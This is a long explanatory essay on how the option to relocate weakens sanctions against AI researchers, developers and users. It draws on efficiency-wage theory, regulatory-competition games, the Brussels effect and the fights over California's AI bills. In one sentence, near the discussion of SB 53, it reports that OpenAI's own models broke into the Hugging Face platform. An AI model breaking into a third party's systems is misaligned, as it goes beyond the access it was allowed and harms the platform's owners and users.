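# How the option to leave weakens sanctions in AI governance

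## What a sanction does, and how an exit option weakens it

A sanction is a loss that someone in authority imposes for a breach of the rules. Examples in AI governance include a laboratory dismissing a researcher, a regulator fining a developer, a government banning a product and a company ending a customer's access to its model. Economic sanctions between states are only one kind. All these measures lose force when the target can carry on elsewhere with little loss. Economists worked out this logic for ordinary jobs in the 1980s, and most of it applies to AI.

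In January 2026 Mira Murati, chief executive of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced that the company had parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. OpenAI, his former employer, announced his return 58 minutes later, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI told its staff that it did not share the concern, and said the hiring had been under way for weeks.

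Murati acted there as an overseer, meaning anyone with power to remove or restrict another party. Boards, regulators, governments and model providers are overseers too. A venue is a place where the sanctioned activity can continue, such as another laboratory, country, hosting site or provider's model. A party's exit option is the best alternative venue open to it, so a researcher with ten poor offers is no harder to discipline than a researcher with one poor offer.

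The exit cost is everything the party loses by moving. It consists of the expense of the move, the loss from going to a less valuable venue, where the pay may be worse or the computers fewer, and any penalty that follows the party, such as a fine that courts in the new country will collect or a bad reputation with future employers.

### A simple model

One inequality captures the main effect. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

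- G is what a party gains from a breach.
- p is the chance that the overseer detects the breach and sanctions it.
- S is what the sanction costs a party that stays.
- X is the exit cost.

For a fine, S is the sum due plus whatever else the party loses because of the finding. A party that is dismissed or banned cannot stay in the ordinary sense, so "staying" here means accepting the overseer's decision and going without the activity. S is then the value of the work that stops.

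Once the sanction arrives, the party compares two losses. It can put up with S, or it can leave and put up with X. It will choose the smaller, which makes min(S, X) the effective penalty. Before the breach, the party expects to pay that penalty with probability p. The sanction therefore deters the breach when

p × min(S, X) > G.

Suppose the breach is worth 10 and the overseer catches half of all breaches.

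| Situation | S | X | Effective penalty | Expected loss | Does the sanction deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit option | 100 | none | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Cheap exit | 100 | 12 | 12 | 6 | No |
| Cheap exit, tenfold sanction | 1,000 | 12 | 12 | 6 | No |
| Costlier exit | 100 | 30 | 30 | 15 | Yes |

Multiplying the sanction by ten has no effect, because the party would leave rather than accept it. Raising the exit cost from 12 to 30 restores deterrence without changing the sanction.

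With these values of G and p, both S and X must exceed G/p, which is 20. Better detection can make up for a low X, within limits. If X stays at 12, the overseer must catch more than 83% of breaches (10/12 is about 0.83). If X falls below 10, even certain detection isn't enough. The usual remedy for patchy enforcement is a heavier penalty for the few offenders who are caught, but raising S has no further effect once it exceeds X.

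Sometimes the exit option makes no difference. If the fine is 15 and the exit cost is 30, the expected loss is 7.5, and the party breaches without leaving. Closing off the exit would not help, because the fine is too small. An overseer whose rules are failing therefore needs to know whether the fine or the exit cost is lower before deciding which to raise.

Parties also differ in how easily they can move. A fine of 100 deters a company whose exit cost is 60 but not one whose exit cost is 12. A rule can therefore work for most of an industry but fail for its most mobile members, which may be the ones the rule was meant to constrain.

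The model is crude. It treats the breach as a single event and assumes that the party knows its own exit cost and keeps the gain after leaving. It also assumes that X is positive, but someone who already holds a better offer would gain by moving even without a sanction, so dismissal mostly determines when they leave. Zoph's case may be close to this if his talks with OpenAI were as far along as OpenAI said.

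### Why dismissal fails when the next job is waiting

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) ask why unemployment persists when wages could in principle fall until everyone had work. In their model, employers cannot observe effort perfectly, so they rely on the threat of dismissal. The strength of that threat depends on how much worse off a worker would be after losing the job.

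In their model all workers are alike, and each chooses between working properly and shirking. The employer catches some shirkers and fires them. The notation is as follows:

- w is the wage.
- e is the cost to the worker of making the effort, so it is also what a shirker saves.
- q is the rate per unit of time at which the employer catches a shirker.
- b is the rate at which workers lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as relocation.
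- r is the rate at which workers discount the future.
- V_u is the expected lifetime utility of an unemployed person.

Write V_s for the expected lifetime utility of an employed shirker and V_n for that of an employed worker who makes the effort. Then

r × V_s = w + (b + q)(V_u − V_s)

r × V_n = w − e + b(V_u − V_n).

Both equations treat a job as an asset. The left side is the return on the asset, and the right side is its current income plus the expected gain or loss from a change in the worker's situation. A shirker collects the full wage and makes no effort but becomes unemployed at rate b + q, while an honest worker puts in effort e and becomes unemployed at the lower rate b.

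Workers make the effort when V_n is at least as large as V_s. Solving the two equations and rearranging gives what Shapiro and Stiglitz call the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ rV_u + (r + b + q)e/q.

The first term on the right is the value, per unit of time, of being out of work. The rest is the extra pay the employer must offer to make the job worth keeping. This extra pay rises when workers dislike effort more, are more impatient, or expect to lose the job soon anyway, and it falls when the employer gets better at catching shirkers.

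The same condition has a shorter form, q(V_s − V_u) ≥ e, which closely resembles the inequality in the simple model. The detection rate q corresponds to p, the saved effort e is the gain from the breach, and V_s − V_u is what the worker loses by being fired. If a fired worker can immediately get an equally good job, V_u equals V_s and the left side is zero. Since e is positive, the condition, in Shapiro and Stiglitz's words, "could never be satisfied". Higher pay does not help if other employers match it, because it makes the next job more attractive by the same amount.

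Most real cases lie somewhere between instant rehiring and long unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz handle them with a job acquisition rate, a, the rate at which unemployed people find work. The average spell out of work is then 1/a. With an unemployment benefit of w̄, the condition becomes

w ≥ w̄ + e + e(a + b + r)/q.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year's effort costs the worker 1, q is 0.5 a year, b is 0.1, r is 0.05, and there is no unemployment benefit. If a fired worker expects to spend a year without a job, the employer must pay at least 3.3 to keep workers honest. The minimum rises to 25.3 if the wait is a month and 105.3 if it is a week. As the wait approaches zero, the required wage grows without limit.

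In this model, unemployment restores discipline, although no employer plans it. Each firm raises its wage so that workers have more to lose if they are dismissed. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the threat of dismissal becomes effective because new jobs are hard to find. A firm that takes on one more worker reduces unemployment and so weakens every other firm's threat, and Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that the hiring firm takes no account of this. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that hires someone a competitor has just dismissed gains a researcher and weakens the competitor's threat against everyone who stayed.

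This argument may apply less to scarce and highly paid specialists. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected the kind of unemployment they described to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled, blue-collar work. They also allowed that other losses from dismissal can maintain discipline even when everyone has a job, including search costs, moving expenses and the loss of skills that are useful only to the old employer. In the simple model, all of these are parts of X.

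The stigma of being fired can also act as a sanction. Shapiro and Stiglitz left it out of their model by assuming that all workers are identical, so a new employer learns nothing about a person from the fact that another firm fired them. They called this their strongest assumption and accepted that stigma could discipline workers even at full employment. But it does so only if the next employer believes the previous one and cares about the firing.

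Shapiro and Stiglitz also considered a performance bond, a sum that the worker deposits and loses if caught shirking. The worker loses the bond however quickly they find another job. Pay that rises with years of service works similarly, because the worker in effect lends the firm part of their early wages and collects it later. But the firm gains by accusing an honest worker and keeping the money, and outsiders can seldom tell who is right. A firm's reputation for fairness helps, though they doubted that it helps enough. Almost any device that makes people lose more by leaving has this drawback, because it gives the overseer more power over people who have done nothing wrong.

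### Three ways in which exit defeats a sanction

Overseers want more from a sanction than deterrence. Exit can weaken a sanction before the breach, before the overseer has decided to act, or after the sanction has been imposed.

**Lost deterrence.** The table shows this case. The party considers the breach in advance, sees that it would lose little by moving, and commits the breach. Whether it is deterred depends on the size of X, and the damage occurs even if the party is never caught and never moves.

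**Continued activity.** Dismissals and bans are also meant to stop the conduct, whether or not they deter anyone. They fail when the party leaves and does the same thing in a new venue. That depends on whether X is smaller than S and whether the new venue has what the activity needs. A move may slow or shrink the activity without ending it. The mover may also still depend on a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers control and that is slow to replace.

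**Forbearance.** An overseer who expects the party to leave may decide not to act, so a sanction can fail even when no one leaves. Suppose that a government would gain 25 from punishing a company but would lose 40 in jobs and tax if the company left. The planned fine is 100 and the company's exit cost is 12. If the government imposes the fine, the company will leave, for a net loss of 15. The government does better with a fine of 11, which the company will pay, but it may think such a small fine isn't worth the trouble. In the model, either S has dropped to just below X or p has dropped towards zero.

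The same measure can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another. In the last row of the table, the exit cost is 30 and the sanction deters a breach worth 10. Another company would gain 18 from the same breach, so it goes ahead, because its expected loss is only 15. When the overseer catches it, it moves abroad and carries on, since leaving costs 30 and staying would cost 100. The threat of the ban has deterred most of the industry, but the ban itself has not stopped the one company that went ahead.

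A sanction can also remove offenders effectively even when it deters poorly. If an overseer catches only one breach in twenty and offenders have nowhere else to go, the expected loss from a sanction of 100 is 5. That is too little to deter a breach worth 10, but each offender the overseer catches is permanently out of the activity.

An overseer's forbearance depends on what it stands to lose by imposing a sanction. A model provider that finds a customer running frauds has little reason to hold back from a ban, because it is glad to lose the account. The customer may still resume the fraud on another provider's model within the day, in which case the ban fails to end the activity even though the provider imposed it without hesitation. A government might be able to stop misconduct by its largest AI company entirely but never try, because it has more to lose.

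Forbearance also depends on what the overseer believes about the company's exit cost. If the government estimates that cost at 12 when it is really 120, it gives up a fine of 100 that the company would have paid. Such cases are hard to study because the record shows no sanctions and no departures, just as it would if the company had fully complied. Counting the companies that have moved will therefore tend to understate the effect of exit on enforcement, while counting threats to move would overstate it if many of them are empty.

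### Exit and voice

The word "exit" in this sense comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* examined what people do when they are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship, and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. A customer can exit by changing supplier or use voice by complaining. A developer can combine the two by lobbying against a rule while looking for offices abroad.

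Hirschman starts with a member who is dissatisfied with an organisation, whereas a sanction starts with an organisation that is dissatisfied with a member. An easy exit strengthens the member's position in both cases, and whether that is welcome depends on who was in the wrong. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes a case in which it was welcomed. In the eighteenth century more wealth took forms that its owners could move, and Montesquieu and Adam Smith approved because the owners' ability to leave restrained arbitrary rule and taxation, a forbearance that benefited the owners.

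Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* later made the link between leaving and bargaining more exact by recasting Hirschman's argument as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Exit causes losses, which the leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Voice means taking part in setting that policy. It takes effort, but it earns the members a share of the joint gain from avoiding exit. The model is about organisations in general, not punishment. Applied to sanctions, it suggests that a party with a believable exit option can put its effort into influencing the rule instead of leaving, and that the overseer has a reason to listen.

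### What moves in AI

Four quite different things can move in AI: people, companies, model weights and users. Their exit costs have little in common.

People who leave an employer keep their skills but lose access to its computers and code. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* describes the leading laboratories as largely staffed by the same few hundred people, who move from one to another. That is a journalist's impression, not a count, but if it is roughly right, a dismissed researcher at this level has only a few possible employers, all of them short of such people. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026) reports that Zoph had moved again by August 2026, to a vice-presidency at Google DeepMind.

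A company can move to another country or restructure so that weaker rules apply to it, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Moving an office may be cheap, but giving up the customers in the old country is usually expensive. If the company keeps selling to them, the old rules may still apply.

Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and copying them leaves the original in place. When a developer publishes them as open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Thinking Machines did this with its Inkling model in July 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). An overseer can still punish the publisher afterwards, but other people already have copies, and their main remaining cost is the hardware to run them.

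Users can move most easily. If a provider closes a user's account, the user can open one with a competitor or download an open model. The user loses a little time and whatever the old model did better, and loses less as competing models become more alike.

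## The view that mobile developers can escape any single overseer

In the simple model, even certain detection does not deter a breach when the exit cost is smaller than the gain. Many people in industry and government think AI developers are close to that position whenever one state or country acts alone. The lawyer Danny Tobey, in *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere*, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* makes a similar comparison to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast.

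On this view, a developer can move because its main assets are staff, money, software and computers, many of them rented. It can serve a customer in Paris from Texas, and several governments would like to host it. If one of them imposes a costly rule, the developer can do the restricted work elsewhere. The strict government then loses jobs and tax, while its citizens are still exposed to the risk over the internet. It also finds it harder to inspect the laboratory or question the staff, so it may end up with less control than before.

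People who accept this argument disagree about the remedy. Some want rules light enough that nobody has a reason to leave, while others want the same rules everywhere.

### Warnings of flight and of losing to China

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers of large models test them for catastrophic risks. Start-ups, venture capitalists and large technology companies opposed it, and some critics said it could drive AI companies out of the state, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release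 models in California".

OpenAI's letter called for federal regulation instead. That fits the argument, since a company cannot escape a federal law by moving from California to Texas. But for the same reason, companies' ability to move between states does not justify light federal rules. Justifying those requires a claim about other countries, usually China.

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Abiri (2025) quotes the remark in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and disputes the whole line of reasoning. A month later, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in a submission to the White House's science and technology office that China's strategic advantages include its ability to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". He reasoned that state laws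 are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

This is an unusual use of the term, because no company moves or restructures in Lehane's account. American developers stay and bear the cost of complying, while their Chinese competitors avoid it and gain an advantage. Lehane counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. He wanted the federal government to offer companies relief from state laws in return for joining a voluntary partnership, which would have replaced some binding state rules.

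Lehane (2025) used both warnings in an August letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He asked the state to spare smaller developers "a liability regime that pushes them out of California", and said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from burdens on their American rivals. Other industry groups emphasize the risk of departure. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that "capital and talent will migrate" if American policymakers copy the European Union's competition rules for large digital platforms.

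The two warnings need different evidence. The warning about flight is right only if developers can move cheaply. The warning about China could be right even if no American developer could ever leave, because it concerns competitors whom the overseer cannot reach. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the warning about China some support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. So competition can make people less careful even when they understand the risk. The experiment cannot show how much a particular state law would help Chinese laboratories compete.

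### Common rules as the remedy

The same fear of competition can lead people to call for more regulation at a higher level. United Nations University wants governance systems that work across borders. In environmental law, Swire argues that competition among American states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. This reasoning supports a federal or international minimum for AI that no single state can undercut.

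People's views of the threat to leave depend on whether they think the rule is worth having. Those who think SB 1047 would have done more harm than good see the threat as a useful check on California, while those who think the bill would have prevented disasters see it as a reason not to leave regulation to any one state.

### Why governments might lower their standards

The theory of regulatory competition was optimistic at first. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described residents choosing among towns by their local policies, as shoppers choose among goods. Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, explains the hope that grew out of this idea, which was that governments would try different rules, people and firms would move to the ones that suited them, and the better rules would spread.

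The pessimistic version is the race to the bottom. Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. One country lowers its standards to attract capital and skilled workers. Other countries lose business and revenue, so they lower theirs too, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed on a common standard.

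In this example with invented numbers, two countries share an AI industry worth 12 in jobs and tax, and a strict safety rule is worth 5 to any country that has it. If both have the same rules, each hosts half the industry. If only one is strict, the whole industry moves to the other. Each cell gives country A's total, then country B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 11, 11 | 5, 12 |
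| **A is lax** | 12, 5 | 6, 6 |

A gets one more by being lax, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both are lax and get 6 each, when they could have had 11 each.

The result depends on what share of firms would move. A country that drops its rule while the other keeps one loses 5 and gains whatever the firms arriving from abroad bring. That gain is 6 if all of the other country's firms move, but only 3 if half do, in which case each country does better to stay strict whatever the other does. With these numbers, the race starts only if more than five-sixths of the firms would move.

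The pessimistic theory holds only if three things are true. Moving must be cheap. The other venue must offer comparable computers, staff and access to customers. And the government must value the firms it would gain or keep more than it values the rule.

Smuha (2021) doubts that moving is easy. She points out that AI companies depend on large energy infrastructure to store and analyse data, that immigration law restricts where workers can go, and that changing a company's legal home can be difficult. Developers have since committed far more to particular places. In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) put OpenAI's planned investment in six data centre sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin at more than $400 billion over three years. These sites make it expensive to leave the United States, but they give OpenAI little reason to stay in California.

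Smuha is less reassuring about the host country's incentives. Dangerous AI will normally do some harm in the country that permits it, which gives the government a reason to be careful. That reason weakens if developers export the product and the harm falls abroad, or if the government does not consider the effect harmful. The country could then regulate a developer loosely and leave others to deal with the consequences.

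Weak enforcement can also have causes unrelated to mobility. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, built a model of users, AI developers and regulators in which nobody can relocate. Making rules costs a regulator c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. If x is the share of users who adopt AI and y the share of developers who comply, a regulator that does its job is worse off than one that does nothing by

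c + x(1 − y)v.

Regulators do better by doing nothing, however severe the punishment would be for the developer. Enforcement can be the better choice if the government rewards regulators for catching offenders, or if users avoid AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. A government that isn't afraid of AI companies leaving may therefore still fail to punish them, because its regulator has little incentive to act.

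In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) survey research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and reduce the theory to two conditions. Firms must cross borders because of differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. The survey finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. AI could be one of the exceptions, since AI products travel over the internet and governments openly compete to host AI developers, but showing this would require evidence from AI itself.

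### A game between governments and companies

Governments can extend the reach of their laws, as well as hold or lower a standard. The theory so far leaves out this response, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include it in a three-step game in *AI regulation*.

A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, it usually begins with conduct inside its borders, where it has police, staff and information and can enforce rules most easily.

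In the second, companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade. Evasion means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the stricter one. This is hard for a car maker, whose products a government can seize at the border, and much easier for a digital service. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. Europeans could still use the service, even though the copying might have broken copyright law if Google had done it in Europe.

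In the third, the government either tolerates the evasion or adopts an extraterritorial rule, one that applies to conduct outside its territory. The United States adopted such a rule in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act after a court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it. In the simple model, such a law raises the exit cost, because whoever moves is still bound by the old obligation.

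The steps can repeat until the players settle into one of four outcomes:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or expects evasion to cost too much to police.
- Companies comply.
- Some comply and others evade, and the government puts up with it.
- Companies leave the market.

Lancieri and colleagues call evasion "relatively rare", even for digital goods, partly because companies expect governments to respond. This counts against the claim that no single overseer can bind a mobile party. In their game, an overseer can often bind companies if they want access to its market and it is willing to extend its law.

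Other governments can make the overseer's job harder. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with its new host through jobs, exports and tax, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak. Lancieri and colleagues treat this as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

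Capture can start a race that would not otherwise happen. In the two-country example, a government that could attract only half of its neighbour's firms would gain 3 and lose 5 by dropping its rule. If those firms also offered investment worth 2.5, the gain would rise to 5.5 and the government would drop the rule.

Extraterritorial rules are only a partial answer, because other countries can adopt them too. Companies then face conflicting obligations and may have to build a separate product for each market, which is expensive for anything that depends on scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four global outcomes, depending on how much that cost matters and how far governments disagree. The last column of the table shows what each outcome would mean for a company that wants to leave.

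| Global outcome | When it arises | Example | What leaving achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Governments tolerate some arbitrage, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection | Some relief from strict rules |
| Harmonisation | Governments find their differences too costly | Merger control | Little, because the rules are similar |
| One state's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | Companies find it cheapest to meet one strict standard everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU rule | Little, if the company still wants that state's customers |
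| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Internet services in China | Relief from the rules, but the loss of the market |

For AI, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict fragmentation, with occasional cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. They think governments care too much about leading in AI to accept one another's rules, and they see a risk that companies will play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. In a shorter account of the work, they suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, may invite companies to move to the United States.

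The EU's AI Act is broad but still leaves gaps. It covers providers whose systems affect the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires those with general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But it is unclear whether that copyright law covers training done outside the EU, so a company may have a reason to train its models elsewhere and sell them in Europe. Companies can exploit other gaps without moving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines "avoision" (defeating a law's purpose without breaking it) under the Act.

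### How a threat works without a move

The government in the earlier example of forbearance would gain 25 from punishing a company and lose 40 if the company left. It should therefore punish only if it thinks the chance of departure is below 62.5% (25/40). If it would lose 250 from the departure, the threshold falls to 10%. The largest developers can therefore deter punishment with less believable threats to leave than smaller developers need.

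California may have been in this position in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies that invoked the innovation race. No company had to leave, and we can't tell from the veto whether any would have left or how much weight Newsom gave to that possibility.

A threat to leave is credible only if leaving would cost the company less than obeying and would also free it from the rule. Lofgren's two possibilities differ on the second condition. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that Wiener replied to OpenAI that leaving California would make no sense, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. On that reading, a company that incorporated in Nevada and kept its Californian customers would still have had to comply. Withholding its models from California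 might have freed it, but it would have lost those customers.

A company's threat to leave is more credible if it has already spent or given up money to back it, by leasing computers abroad, moving a research team or holding back a product. Apple and Meta, for example, have withheld some AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable rules. A warning letter is weaker evidence because it costs almost nothing to send, even for a company that would never leave.

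### What would count against this view

The strongest evidence against this view would be mobile developers obeying one government's strict and expensive rule without moving the restricted work elsewhere. Compliance with an inexpensive rule proves little, since even a company that could easily leave would rather pay a small cost than move. The view would also be weakened if a developer moved and the first government still collected its fine or stopped the conduct, or if governments kept tightening their rules while their neighbours loosened theirs.

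The warning about China needs a separate test. If it is right, Chinese developers should gain more customers or technical advantage in places where rules burden their American competitors than in similar places without such rules. The warning is much weaker if they do not, or if regulators can make them comply as a condition of selling there.

*The Race to the Middle* argues that American states tend to drift towards mainstream rules, partly because corporations want regimes they already know. OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law on AI safety and transparency that it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the state to require monitoring of models during development and stronger security. A week later,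 OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" a bill on chatbots and children's safety. OpenAI would have little reason to ask its home state for more strict rules if it expected them to drive developers away.

A less generous explanation is that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation, since it made the SB 53 request a month after its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly requirements could also form a "moat" against smaller competitors. SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the moat would keep out start-ups only if the state extended the requirements to them and they could not escape the rules by moving.

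## The view that most threats to leave are empty

Senator Wiener replied to OpenAI that SB 1047 would cover any company doing business in California. The same point applies to many other threats to leave, because a company would have to give up its customers in a place to escape the law there, and that may cost more than obeying. The federal government could also probably stop the largest American developers from moving their computers and money abroad. If these arguments are right, the exit cost X is much higher than the companies suggest.

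### Why companies obey a large market

The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's influence over companies elsewhere. The idea builds on the "California effect", David Vogel's 1995 name for the way strict Californian rules spread to other states. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The people or things the rules cover must be unable to move away, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate product for each market.

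Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, refine these conditions and apply them to a draft of the EU's AI Act. They divide a company's choice into two decisions, whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version in other countries too. A threat to leave concerns only the first decision. The second matters when the harm can cross borders, because a company that complies in the EU may still sell a non-compliant version elsewhere.

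They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market. The 15% was the EU's share of world output, while spending figures suggested about 20% and the European Commission's estimate, based on software, was 22%. California's market is smaller, but its economy is the largest of any American state. All these figures predate the AI industry's recent growth.

A rough calculation shows that leaving the EU can cost a company more than the largest fine. Suppose a company has worldwide revenue of €1 billion, earns 15% of it in the EU and keeps half of its revenue as profit. Its EU profit is €75 million a year. The largest fine in the draft act was 6% of worldwide turnover (or €30 million, if that was more), which comes to €60 million. The company would therefore lose more by giving up one year of EU business than by paying the fine. If it keeps only a fifth of its revenue, its EU profit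 is €30 million a year, and leaving costs more than the fine after two years. Many AI companies lose money, however, and for them the value of staying depends on profits they hope to make later.

Enforcement is the weaker part of the EU's position. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish the power to impose large penalties from the staff and money needed to find violations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. Regulators issued about 91 fines in its first year and had issued 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Ireland handles many of the cases against Google and Facebook because their European headquarters are there. A company that depends too heavily on the EU market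 to leave can still influence which member state polices it. For the AI Act, the Commission expected each member state to hire between 1 and 25 extra people. Access to a large market raises X but does not raise p, the chance of detection and punishment.

The EU meets the condition of having strict rules more easily than the United States does, and California meets it more easily than most states. In 2020, for example, Californians voted 56% to 44% to strengthen a two-year-old privacy law.

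Whether the target can move depends on what the rule covers. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay put, with capital, which can go elsewhere when rules become a burden. Europeans will not emigrate to use a chatbot, and they cannot avoid the AI Act by importing one, because the act covers imports. Businesses that buy AI have more choice. A manufacturer that dislikes the rules on software for managing workers could build its next factory outside the EU, though moving an existing one would seldom be profitable. Siegmann and Anderljung also think research would probably leave if the act regulated it directly. This is a large concession, since some of the most serious risks may arise during development, before a developer has sold anything.

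The last condition depends on how early in development the two versions of a product must diverge. Take a company that has already paid to comply in the EU and is deciding what to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison, in slightly simplified notation, says that it will sell the compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D.

Here R₁ is the revenue that the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a laxer version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. Suppose the compliant version would earn 100 and cost 10 to run, while the laxer one would earn 105, cost 2 to run and have a fixed cost of 1. The company makes 90 from the compliant version and 102 − D from the laxer one, so it keeps a single product only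 if D is more than 12. D depends on what the rule requires. It is close to zero for a notice that a chatbot is not human, which a company can easily add in one market and not another, but very high if the company would have to train a large model twice.

Companies do sometimes choose the single product, as some did under the GDPR. Jeremy Colvin's 2019 survey, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a similar effect for medical devices and perhaps for some general-purpose models, but not for credit scoring or policing, where suppliers tend to be local. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that the effect would be limited, and Almada and Radu (2024) warn in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the act could even reduce the global reach of EU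 policy. These disagreements are about how far European rules spread, and companies could still find the EU too valuable to leave even if Engler is right.

### Rules about customers and rules about training

Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used Bradford's conditions to estimate whether companies would follow three kinds of Californian rule outside the state.

| What the rule depends on | Chance of a California effect | Main reason |
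|---|---|---|
| Personal data from Californians in the training set | About 80% | Developers cannot reliably find and remove it |
| Computing power used in training | About 20% | Little public demand for such rules, and developers could offer a smaller version |
| Riskiness of the use, as in the EU's draft act | About 80% | The EU's rules would reinforce California's |

These are one author's judgements, and the low figure means that developers might sell a different model in California, not that they would leave. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a developer could offer Californians an early copy that falls below the legal threshold and sell the finished model elsewhere. Josephson's other reason is out of date. He found no serious public discussion of regulating models by size, but two years later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did so.

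He also argues, more importantly for sanctions, that a rule covering only models built in California would be easy to escape. Google and Meta listed no data centres in the state at the time, though both had them in neighbouring states. A developer could run its training remotely in Nevada and keep every Californian customer. In a 2025 submission to the British government, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI similarly said that companies decide where to train based partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". If California instead barred models without certain safeguards from entering the state, it would not matter where they were trained.

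Suppose the safeguards cost a developer 20, moving its training runs costs 3, and its Californian business is worth 60. The developer will move its training runs to avoid a rule that covers models trained in California, but it will obey a rule that covers models sold there, even if both rules require the same safeguards.

A rule about customers also has limits. Josephson notes that California cannot regulate commerce between states, although he thinks it can ban products it finds dangerous. The rule also applies only when a company sells something. Bradford observes in her book on the Brussels effect that the EU has had little success exporting its human rights standards, because it has no product to turn away at the border. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research may be in a similar position. A government could make safe internal use a condition of selling the laboratory's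 other models, but it would then have to find out how the laboratory uses the model in another state or country.

### The home government could block the exit

Anders Woodruff's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (Redwood Research, February 2026) makes a separate argument about a leading developer that wants to escape American control altogether, perhaps because of a restrictive law or a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Department of War. Renting computers from American cloud companies would leave the developer exposed to the same government, so it would have to move its chips, as well as its staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

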